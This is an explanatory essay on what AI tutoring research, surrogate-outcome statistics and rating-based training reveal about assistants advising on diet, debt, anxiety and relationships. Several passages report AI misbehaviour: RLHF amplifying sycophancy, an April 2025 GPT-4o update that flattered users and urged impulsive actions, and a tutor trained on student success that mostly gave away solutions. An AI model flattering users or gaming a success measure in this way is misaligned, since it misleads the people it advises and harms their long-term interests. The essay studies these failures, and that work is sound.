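# What AI tutoring can and cannot teach about assistants for diet, money, mental health and relationships

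## Why AI tutoring is used as a model for other kinds of advice

An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that answers requests in ordinary prose. An AI tutor is an assistant set up to help a student learn, often by instructing the model to give hints and withhold the answer. Tutoring comes up often in arguments about how AI assistants should behave, because it is easy to see the difference between what a student asks for and what is in the student's interest. A student may want the answer to a homework problem, but will later need to solve it alone, and researchers can measure whether the student can.

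Those who cite tutoring usually want assistants to serve people's long-term interests, meaning what would make their lives go better over months or years, which may differ from what they ask for now. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticize developers for assuming that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. They find that the two conflict especially sharply in education. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point to parents, therapists and mentors, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being.

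### Four requests from outside the classroom

Outside school, people bring AI assistants requests like these. A man asks for a meal plan to lose five kilograms before a wedding in six weeks. A woman who already owes money on two credit cards asks how to get the cheapest loan for a new car. A man lying awake over an email to his manager asks, for the fourth time that night, for reassurance that it wasn't rude. A woman asks for help writing a message to end contact with her sister after a quarrel.

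The *outcome* of such a conversation is the result we care about, measured after the conversation has ended, such as the dieter's health a year later or whether the man with the email still loses sleep to such worries next month. A *proxy* is something easier to measure that people use in place of the outcome. The man's thumbs-up for the fourth reassurance and his calm as he closes the app are both proxies. The dieter's weight on the wedding day is also a proxy if we care about his health, although, like an outcome, it is measured after the conversation.

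*Paternalism* means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Suppose the woman with the credit cards wants to keep her borrowing cheap, and the assistant withholds the loan comparison until she has looked at what the cards cost her. This is paternalism about means, because it steers how she pursues a goal she already has. Trying to talk her out of wanting a car would be paternalism about ends, because it would steer which goals she pursues. Giving her the comparison she asked for and also telling her the cards' interest rate would be neither.

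*Consent* is informed, voluntary and revocable permission to be treated in a certain way. The man with the email could have given it when he was calmer, by asking the assistant to refuse to reassure him a second time, knowing roughly how the refusal would feel and how to turn it off. The woman writing to her sister has not given such consent, because she asked only for help with wording.

### How training on ratings can reward the wrong answer

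Companies train assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The company uses many of these choices to build a reward model, which scores answers. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. The company then adjusts the assistant toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Raters judge answers immediately, and neither they nor the company find out how the advice turned out, such as whether someone who asked about buying a car could afford it.

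Raters may like to be told that they are right. *Sycophancy* is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given to please the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training increases it. In the paper's idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the company optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In this account, training increases agreement with a user's mistake exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones.

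An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to agree with a mistake or correct it, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. In the standard formula, that preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. With β at 4, training makes the agreeing answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the correcting one, so the assistant now agrees with the mistake 88 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such score gaps were common.

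The evidence suggests that real raters' preference for agreeable answers is milder than is usually claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three collections of human choices. They counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. But the difference rose to 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, a case worryingly similar to the message to the sister. In Community Alignment, a collection with raters from five countries, the difference for such claims was slightly negative, so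 the preference depends a good deal on who is rating and what they think they are rating.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company followed the users' response and released it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The company thought that several changes, including the use of thumbs ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

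Sometimes a proxy is the declared goal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with user engagement as the target. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to pick training examples. They considered these signals too noisy for the main reward, so they based it on the judgments of trained annotators. They tested each new version for seven days, and seven of the eight raised engagement. Engagement may be a reasonable goal for entertainment, but by that measure the man's fourth request for reassurance is also a success.

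### The high-school mathematics trial

In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey access to one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or to neither. This is the experiment people cite most readily for the gap between immediate help and later benefit. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

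Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practiced. The exam was an *unassisted test*, which shows what a person can do without the assistant. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades, and hired graders marked them using a rubric that teachers had written. Teachers also wrote the problems, following the education ministry's syllabus. The syllabus is an *external standard*, a definition of success that neither the user nor the assistant sets.

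The three arms differed only in the practice period, and the researchers assigned whole classrooms to each arm. Control students had their textbook and notes. Students in the "GPT Base" arm also had a plain chat window, with a model instructed to tutor them through the problem and follow their instructions carefully. In the "GPT Tutor" arm the window looked the same, but the hidden instructions were much longer. They included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to those mistakes. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, give as little information as would help, and never give the full solution.

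| Arm | Practice score, assistant available | Exam score, no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Control (textbook and notes) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, difference from control | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, difference from control | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no detectable difference) |

Scores run from 0 to 1. The loss in the GPT Base arm was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group that researchers use to compare effects across studies.

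This trial's exam results are less encouraging than its reputation for showing that a well-designed tutor works. The guardrails removed a loss but did not produce a gain. Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, then did no better than the control group on the exam. In a preregistered comparison, the 95 percent confidence interval for the guarded tutor's effect ran from −0.030 to +0.018, which is consistent with a benefit of at most about two points in a hundred.

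Bastani and colleagues concluded that the plain version did harm because students used it as a crutch. That seems likely, since students in this arm mostly copied in the question or asked for the answer. GPT-4, a model long since superseded, answered the practice problems correctly only 51 percent of the time, but the researchers found no evidence that students did worst on the exam problems whose practice counterparts it most often got wrong through faulty reasoning. The guarded tutor had both the teachers' solutions and an instruction to give hints. No arm had one without the other, so the trial cannot show how much of the harm was reduced by withholding answers and how much by having correct ones.

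The exam also took place within the same 90 minutes as the practice, so it is a weak proxy for long-term effects. Longer-term studies are inconclusive. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. However, the records don't identify which students used AI. In a randomized experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates with ordinary chatbots scored higher on unaided tests.

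### The three lessons, in a form one can test

The lesson about *proxies* is to judge an assistant by users' later results without it, not by their satisfaction. The prediction is that users will sometimes rate the worse of two versions more highly, and that a later unassisted test will reveal the error. The Turkish trial supports this. Students in the GPT Base arm did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. When asked how much exam time they would trade for the assistant's help, GPT Base students offered a little over two minutes more than the control students did, and GPT Tutor students offered nearly four minutes more.

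A later test can also mislead. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor model by rewarding it according to how often a simulated student, itself a language model, solved the problem after their conversation. In some versions, they subtracted a penalty when other models judged the teaching poor. Without the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With a heavy penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4 percent of conversations, and the success rate rose by 21.2 points. The simulated student still had the whole conversation available when it answered, so some of the 36.2-point gain may have come from copying.

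The lesson about *paternalism* is that an assistant can serve users by giving less help than they ask for. The matching prediction is that people will fare better later if their assistant withholds part of what they request than if it supplies it. GPT Tutor students scored 0.028 higher on the exam than GPT Base students, with a confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.052. This result supports withholding some help over giving it freely, but not the stronger claim that people are better off with an assistant that withholds help than with no assistant. The steering also concerned only how students learned mathematics, since nobody had asked the assistant to decide whether they should learn it.

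The lesson about *consent* is that a person who takes on a goal also gives permission for some resistance along the way. If so, people who chose the goal and knew about the resistance beforehand should tolerate it, leave it on when they could turn it off, and still approve of it afterward. The trial provides almost no evidence on this, because the researchers assigned the guarded tutor by classroom and students could not see its instructions. Any permission they gave was implied by being at school. For everyday advice, Anderson and colleagues propose something closer to real consent. Users would pick the assistant's role (one that carries out requests, one that thinks along, or a coach that challenges) and could overrule its objections, neither of which the Turkish students could do.

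None of the four people with evening requests is taking a course. No teacher has written a correct answer to the quarrel with the sister, and the man with the email has no exam on Friday. Anyone who wants to apply a lesson from tutoring to these requests has to ask which features of tutoring it depends on, and whether those features, or substitutes for them, are present.

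## What curricula, tests and teachers each contribute

A school does several jobs at once, and people who cite tutoring as a model for other advice can easily forget to say which of those jobs their argument depends on. When a class learns compound interest, for example, the syllabus lists it as something students should be able to do by the summer, so neither the students nor the tutor has to decide whether it is worth learning. The students take a test on Friday without the tutor, and by Monday the teacher knows who can calculate compound interest. The teacher has also watched them work all week and can tell any of them to put the chatbot away.

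The curriculum sets the goal that ratings ought to track. Without that goal, nobody can say that a good rating is misleading.

Students take the Friday test without assistance, and the results are available within a week. A company that changes its tutor every month can therefore compare this month's version with last month's. It couldn't do this with results that took ten years, because they would only be about a product it had withdrawn long before.

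Teachers observe students independently, which matters because students often can't tell what they have misunderstood, and an assistant has only what they type to go on. Teachers also have the authority to set rules. If a teacher requires students to make a first attempt without help, they may complain, but few would call the rule intrusive. An assistant that imposed the same rule on a stranger would need some other justification.

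Schools also sort students into groups and give them all the same exam, which allowed the researchers in the Turkish trial to attribute differences in scores to the tutors.

### Six questions to ask of any area

These functions can come apart, so it helps to ask about each of them separately:

1. Is there an agreed goal, which someone other than the user and the assistant has stated?
2. Can anyone measure progress toward it while the person works without the assistant?
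3. Does the result arrive soon enough to change how the assistant behaves?
4. Can we tell whether the assistant caused the result?
5. Does an independent observer see how the person is doing?
6. Is someone entitled to set the terms, including when the assistant may hold back help?

The man who wants reassurance about his email would probably agree that he wants to sleep better, so he may have a goal, though nobody else has stated it. Someone could ask him in a month how he is sleeping, but by then his manager may have sent a friendly reply, and he would be sleeping better whatever the assistant had told him. Nobody else sees the conversation, and nobody has given the assistant the right to refuse him.

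Some lessons from tutoring can still apply when the answer to one question is "no". A company can judge an assistant by later results if it has a goal, a measure and some way to attribute the result, even if nobody has authority over the user. To let the assistant refuse a request for the user's own good, the company also needs somebody entitled to make that rule, who may be the user. Most answers fall somewhere between yes and no, as they do in schooling.

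### Do better test scores lead to better lives?

The goal in a syllabus usually stands in for a longer-term one. Parents care about a ten-year-old's arithmetic score mainly because they expect arithmetic to matter later. The same score can therefore be the outcome when we ask whether a tutor taught arithmetic, but a proxy when we ask whether schooling improved the child's life.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, checked how good a proxy it is. They linked the records of about a million children in a large American school district to later tax records. For each teacher they estimated *value-added*, the amount by which the teacher raises students' test scores after allowing for earlier scores and background. They then fitted the equation

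Y = a + κm + η

Here Y is a former student's earnings, adjusted for background, and a is a constant. The teacher's value-added in one grade is m, measured in standard deviations across teachers, and η covers everything else that affects earnings. They wanted to estimate κ, the change in earnings from having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single year. They rated each teacher using only test scores from other years' classes. Otherwise, a teacher who happened to get an able class would have seemed to raise both scores and earnings, even if the teaching had affected neither.

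Having a teacher one standard deviation better raised students' earnings at age 28 by 1.34 percent and the share in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent. These effects are sizable for one teacher in one year. Chetty and colleagues also calculated the earnings gain that test scores alone would predict. Such a teacher raises students' scores by 0.13 standard deviations, and students who score one standard deviation higher than otherwise similar students earn about 12 percent more at 28. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.55 percent, close to the 1.34 percent they observed.

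This is good evidence that test scores carry information about adult life, but the earnings figure depends on the assumption that, after adjusting for prior scores and other characteristics, better teachers did not have students who would have earned more anyway. For college attendance, the researchers checked this by looking at what happened when teachers joined or left a school, and they got almost the same answer, 0.86 points. They had too little data to repeat the check for earnings.

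The children were 12 on average when they had these teachers, so it took about 16 years to get the result. Teachers' effects on test scores faded rapidly in the following grades, but an effect later appeared in earnings. Someone who had looked only at scores two or three years on might well have concluded that the better teacher made little lasting difference.

The value of a test-score gain also depends on the subject. In elementary schools, a gain from English teaching improved the quality of the colleges students later attended 2.3 times as much as an equal gain from mathematics teaching. The researchers measured a college's quality by how much its earlier students earned. Since the value of a gain differs this much between subjects within one school district, it would be rash to assume we know what a gain on a tutoring test is worth elsewhere.

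Test scores also miss much of what teachers contribute. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, measured teachers' effects on ninth-graders' behavior, using absences, suspensions, course grades and whether students repeated the year. These effects were only weakly correlated with the same teachers' effects on test scores, and they predicted larger effects on high school completion than the test-score effects did. An earlier version of the paper (Jackson, 2016) reported that using both kinds of measure, instead of test scores alone, more than doubled the predictable variation in teachers' longer-run effects.

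*The Effects of Teacher Quality*, a study of North Carolina school and court records, found that teachers' effects on test scores were associated with their effects on college attendance, but not with whether their students were later arrested. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance did reduce later arrests. A school system that rates teachers by test scores alone therefore puts more weight on college than on preventing arrests, perhaps without anyone having chosen that priority.

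In at least one case, better results on a first test were followed by worse results later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used data from the US Air Force Academy, which had assigned students to professors at random and required them to take follow-on courses in a set sequence. When a professor's students did well in the first mathematics course, they did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students' evaluations of their professors predicted results in the current course but poorly predicted results in the next one. Teaching narrowly to the first exam would produce this pattern, but other causes might too.

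The negative correlation was small, according to *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post about the study of more than 10,000 students, so a good grade in the first course was not a bad sign for any particular student. But if the academy had kept the professors with the best first-course results in the hope of preparing students better, it would probably have left students slightly less prepared.

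### Expert ratings and learning gains in StudentBench

Tutoring's advantage is that researchers can check a plausible measure of good teaching against a test within an afternoon. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *StudentBench*. In the summer of 2026, they recruited 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Finally, they took a second test without help, with different questions on the same skills. Neither the human nor the AI tutors saw the second test beforehand.

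Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. Students with a human tutor gained 7.04 points more than the video group. In a direct comparison, students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors. The researchers called the two equivalent because the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference, from −2.18 to 1.03 points, lay within their chosen margin of 4.09 points either way, which is a quarter of a standard deviation of the gains.

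That margin is generous, since AI tutoring could have lost more than half of the human tutors' advantage over the videos and still fallen within it. The verbal section did not pass the equivalence test on its own. The human tutoring results also come from only 140 sessions with a small number of tutors, so the evidence for equivalence is weaker than the total of 2,383 participants suggests. The evidence that AI tutors outperformed the videos is much stronger.

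The second part of the study is more relevant to the question of proxies. Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans, including practice problems, that different models had written for the same student. The tutors did not know which model had written which plan. Their preferences over 2,028 comparisons clearly separated the models. In lesson planning, for example, nine of the twelve other entries differed significantly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

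The researchers also checked tutoring transcripts against six rules drawn from research on learning. One rule was that tutors should ask students to explain their reasoning, and another was that they should invite students early on to attempt a problem. The models again fell into distinct groups, this time by company. The table shows the average share of the six rules that sessions met, for the human tutors and for the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring of the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections in the same version.

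| Tutor | Teaching rules met | Gain on the second test, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning setting | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |

The human tutors met the fewest rules, yet only three of the 12 AI tutors had larger gains. The humans' low rule count is partly an artifact, because they spoke while the AI tutors typed, and one rule requires messages of at least 140 words. But the AI tutors' gains don't follow the ratings either, and models with poor ratings still matched the human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues found no detectable difference in gains among the 12. If all of them had been equally good, chance alone would have produced differences at least this large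 about three times in four.

Good teaching may still make a difference. Each tutor's average gain is uncertain by about two and a half points either way, so the tests could have missed differences of a few points, and an hour may be too short for a better lesson plan to improve scores. But the expert ratings alone would suggest that the choice of model mattered a good deal for learning, and the test results don't support that.

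Engagement was no better as a guide to which tutor to choose. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies went with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. But across the 12 tutors, whose typical reply times ranged from about 2 to 31 seconds, the rank correlation between reply time and average gain was practically zero (−0.007). With only 12 tutors, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship, but their results gave a company no evidence that students would learn more from a faster tutor.

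The researchers also tried giving the AI tutors fuller teaching instructions, which included asking students for explanations and predictions, and for an attempt before giving a hint. In an early mathematics pilot, students gained 8.85 points on average with the fuller instructions and 14.27 with the short ones. In later groups with two other models, students gained more with the fuller instructions. After adjustment, none of these differences was statistically significant. Many teachers would endorse the fuller instructions, and they may be right, but the test results did not consistently show that following them helped.

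*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models on nearly 6,000 constructed student questions and conversations, but no student took a test afterward. In one example, a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that asks the student to substitute and check counts as safe, while one that answers "5" and shows the working counts as harmful. The average rate of what the researchers call pedagogical harm rose from 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in longer conversations, which they had designed to push the tutor step by step toward bad teaching. The standard may well be right, and the Turkish trial gives it some support, but StudentBench is a reason to want test results before choosing a tutor by such a score.

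StudentBench cannot show whether the gains lasted, because the second test came straight after the tutoring. It also had no group that spent the hour working through practice problems alone, so some of the six-point advantage may have come from practice that students could have done without a tutor. The researchers paid each participant $50 for finishing a session, and without the money some participants might have given up on a tutor that made them work.

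### How much of the research can show cause and effect

A test score does not show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers need a fair comparison, and many education papers lack one. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 of them, about 3 percent, met the review's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect.

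Using a randomized trial or a close substitute was not enough to meet the standard. Of 868 newly added papers, 201 used one. After screening by a language model, 97 went to human reviewers, who accepted 32. The screening may have missed some good studies, and the collection consists mostly of preprints, so the exact count matters less than the proportion.

The accepted studies had mixed results. AI more often helped students who used it to understand new material than students who used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. In several studies, students reported a better experience with AI but learned no more. Some American studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether they last much longer. In colleges and universities, tools meant to support students' well-being had some benefits for resilience and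 social connection, but no effect on the measures of depression, anxiety and stress that researchers tested. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, Schwartz (2026) also described some uses as more promising than others, with caveats on almost all of them.

Summaries of this research can be less reliable than the best single studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies and all reached positive conclusions about AI in education. The auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, also described the large syntheses as deeply flawed. Anyone who hears that "the research" supports AI tutoring should therefore ask which study the speaker means and what the comparison group did.

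### Who watches, and who sets the terms

Teachers are not always independent observers, because test scores can reflect on them too. Chetty and colleagues left the top 1 percent of teachers by value-added out of their main estimates. These teachers' classes were more likely than others to show very large gains one year and steep losses the next, a pattern that suggests test tampering. They had very little effect on their students' long-term outcomes, and including them lowered the estimated long-term effects of value-added by 10 to 30 percent. Chetty and colleagues thought value-added could help schools evaluate teachers, but only if it stayed about as informative once schools used it that way.

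*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools that illustrates what a teacher's authority adds to an AI tutor. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi's online mathematics platform and tested a model built for teaching. Human tutors read every message the model drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. They approved 76.4 percent of 3,617 messages with tiny edits or none. Students with this supervised help answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor alone. The interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the supervised model may have been no better than a human tutor alone.

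When the tutors did step in, they often made the model push less. The model had instructions to guide students with questions, and 44.3 percent of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating students. One tutor described students who had the answer and wanted to move on while the model kept asking how they had got there. Another 19.5 percent of edits changed the tone. A company that copied the model's persistent questioning into another kind of assistant, without the tutors, would lose the people who noticed when a student had had enough. The trial had no group using the AI unsupervised, so it can't show how much difference the tutors' judgment made.

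Someone can also have the authority to set terms without being open about them. The StudentBench participants had agreed to take part in research. But the AI tutors' instructions set a high score on the second test as the ultimate goal, while telling the tutors to speak to students about learning and doing their best on the GRE. This hardly matters in an hour of test practice, because the two aims are close. It would matter more if an assistant had an undisclosed goal while advising someone about a debt or a quarrel with a sister.

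Schooling therefore differs from the other areas only in degree. Schools have quick tests that students take alone, which makes research much easier. But people still disagree about what schooling is for, few studies of AI in education can show cause and effect, and the people who observe students sometimes have a stake in their scores. Another area may even provide better evidence on particular questions. For example, a monthly bank statement shows what a person owes, regardless of what they have told the assistant.

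## Testing whether a short-term measure tracks a long-term interest

Regulators once approved a new drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

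A company that relies on ratings reasons much as the regulators did. It may have good evidence that users who rate their conversations highly are doing better a year later, and that a new version of its assistant gets higher ratings. Those findings don't show whether giving everyone the new version would leave them better off, which is what the company needs to know. A *surrogate* is a proxy that someone has tested and found to predict how an intervention changes the outcome. Researchers often use the word for untested candidates too, so the name isn't evidence that a measure has passed such a test.

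### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the most influential definition of a valid short-term measure in 1989. According to Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a test of whether the treatment affected the measure to also be a valid test of whether it affected the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* presents his criteria as four requirements. Here Z is the assistant a person used, S is the short-term measure, Y is the outcome, and P(Y | Z) is the distribution of outcomes among people with a given assistant.

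1. The choice of assistant affects the outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
2. The choice of assistant affects the short-term measure: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The outcome depends on the measure: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Among people with the same value of the measure, the choice of assistant makes no further difference to the outcome: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the measure must capture every way the assistant affects the outcome. Practice scores in the Turkish mathematics trial don't meet it. Students who practised with the plain chat window scored lower on the exam than other students with the same practice scores.

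Researchers usually check this requirement with a significance test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examines whether multiple sclerosis patients' relapses in the first year of treatment can serve as a surrogate for lasting disability at two years. Under its version of the criteria, the drug's effect on disability should no longer be statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for relapses. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is gone, because a small trial can easily miss an effect that exists. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, note that the criteria can therefore rule out a bad surrogate but never confirm a good one. They also consider the standard unrealistically high, since few measures capture everything a treatment does.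 A measure may also pass for one treatment and fail for another.

Medical statisticians now often pool many trials instead. Weir and Taylor distinguish two kinds of association that pooling can reveal. In an individual-level association, patients who do better on the measure also tend to do better on the outcome. In a trial-level association, treatments with larger effects on the measure also tend to have larger effects on the outcome. A company choosing between versions of an assistant needs the trial-level kind, so StudentBench's comparison across twelve tutors was more useful than a correlation among students would have been. With enough trials, statisticians can also estimate how large an effect on the measure must be to predict an effect on the outcome.

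### The surrogate index

Often no single dataset contains the treatment, the measure and the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method for this situation. It needs an experiment that recorded S but ended too early to record Y, and a separate set of older records that contains both S and Y. From the older records, the researcher estimates the average outcome for people with each combination of short-term measures and background characteristics X, such as age:

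μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment was randomized, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | Z = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | Z = 0]

With one measure and a straight-line relationship, this is just the slope from the older records multiplied by the treatment's effect on the measure. The estimate is correct under three assumptions, in which ⊥ means "is independent of":

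- *Unconfoundedness:* within groups of similar people, who got which assistant was as good as random. In symbols, Z ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the new assistant, Y(0) the outcome with the old one, and likewise for S.
- *Surrogacy:* the short-term measures capture the whole effect on the outcome, so Z ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. This is Prentice's fourth requirement, with an allowance for background characteristics.
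- *Comparability:* the measures predict the outcome equally well in both datasets, so G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G records which dataset a person comes from.

Randomization satisfies the unconfoundedness assumption. But Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot tell from the two datasets whether all the assumptions hold. Testing that requires data on the treatment, the short-term measure and the long-term outcome for the same people.

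This test was possible for GAIN, a Californian program that helped welfare recipients find work, because earlier researchers had followed the participants for nine years. The long-term results for one site, Riverside, were set aside and then predicted from early results there and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. The program had actually raised Riverside participants' average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect later faded.

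Among people with the same record in the first quarter, those in the program still did 5.2 points better over the nine years, so a single quarter missed most of the effect. Among people with the same record over all six quarters, the gap was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparability failed the corresponding test, though only by about one point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

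This result is impressive, but the case was unusually favorable because early employment was part of the nine-year average that the index had to predict. A satisfaction rating is not part of someone's long-term health in the same way. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine long-running trials in development economics and found that its estimates tended to be too low. A company that trusted such an index could therefore reject a useful assistant as well as approve a harmful one.

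### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose a company is testing a new version of an assistant that plans all of a user's meals. The long-term outcome is the quality of the user's diet a year later, after the subscription has ended. The new version raises satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations (SD). In older records, people who were one SD more satisfied had diets 0.5 SD better a year later. The company would therefore forecast that the new version improves diet quality by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 SD.

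But the new version also does work that users had been doing themselves, such as choosing recipes and keeping track of what they ate. They get less practice, and their later diets are 0.35 SD worse as a result. If satisfaction does improve diet at the rate the records suggest, then

Y = 0.5S − 0.35Z + e

where Z is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and e covers everything else. The true effect is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 SD, so the company would have forecast a benefit from an assistant that does harm.

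| What the company measures | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, in a randomized trial | The new version is 0.4 SD better |
| The same, plus older records of satisfaction and later diet | Forecast of +0.20 SD |
| The same, plus users' own effort in both datasets | Forecast of −0.15 SD |
| Satisfaction and diet a year later, in the same randomized trial | Actual effect of −0.15 SD, and diets 0.35 SD worse among equally satisfied users |

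Measuring users' effort would have helped, but collecting more ratings would not, because the ratings are accurate. Suppose the new version cuts effort by 0.7 SD, each SD of effort improves later diet by 0.5 SD, and effort and satisfaction were unrelated in the older records. The index then predicts, without a year's wait, that diet will worsen by 0.15 SD (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.15). But this works only if someone suspects beforehand that effort matters, whereas a trial that measures diet directly would reveal the harm even if nobody did.

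The company would have to follow about 700 people in each group for the year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall harm of 0.15 SD at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need only about 100 in each group to detect that equally satisfied users had diets 0.35 SD worse. A study too small to show that the assistant does harm could therefore still show that satisfaction is a poor guide to diet quality.

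### Other ways a correlation can mislead

MacCormick and colleagues summarize three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed asking before relying on a surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the measure, as the meal planner does? Could something else explain why the measure and the outcome go together? Could the treatment improve the measure in some people, while the measure affects the outcome only in others?

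A common cause could easily explain a link between satisfaction and later diet. Someone who is having an easy month may rate the assistant generously and also cook more. Raising their rating would then not change their diet. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes can make the forecast wrong even if the short-term measures capture the treatment's whole effect. For example, a change to an online service could then raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of people who stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends Athey and colleagues' method to allow for hidden causes.

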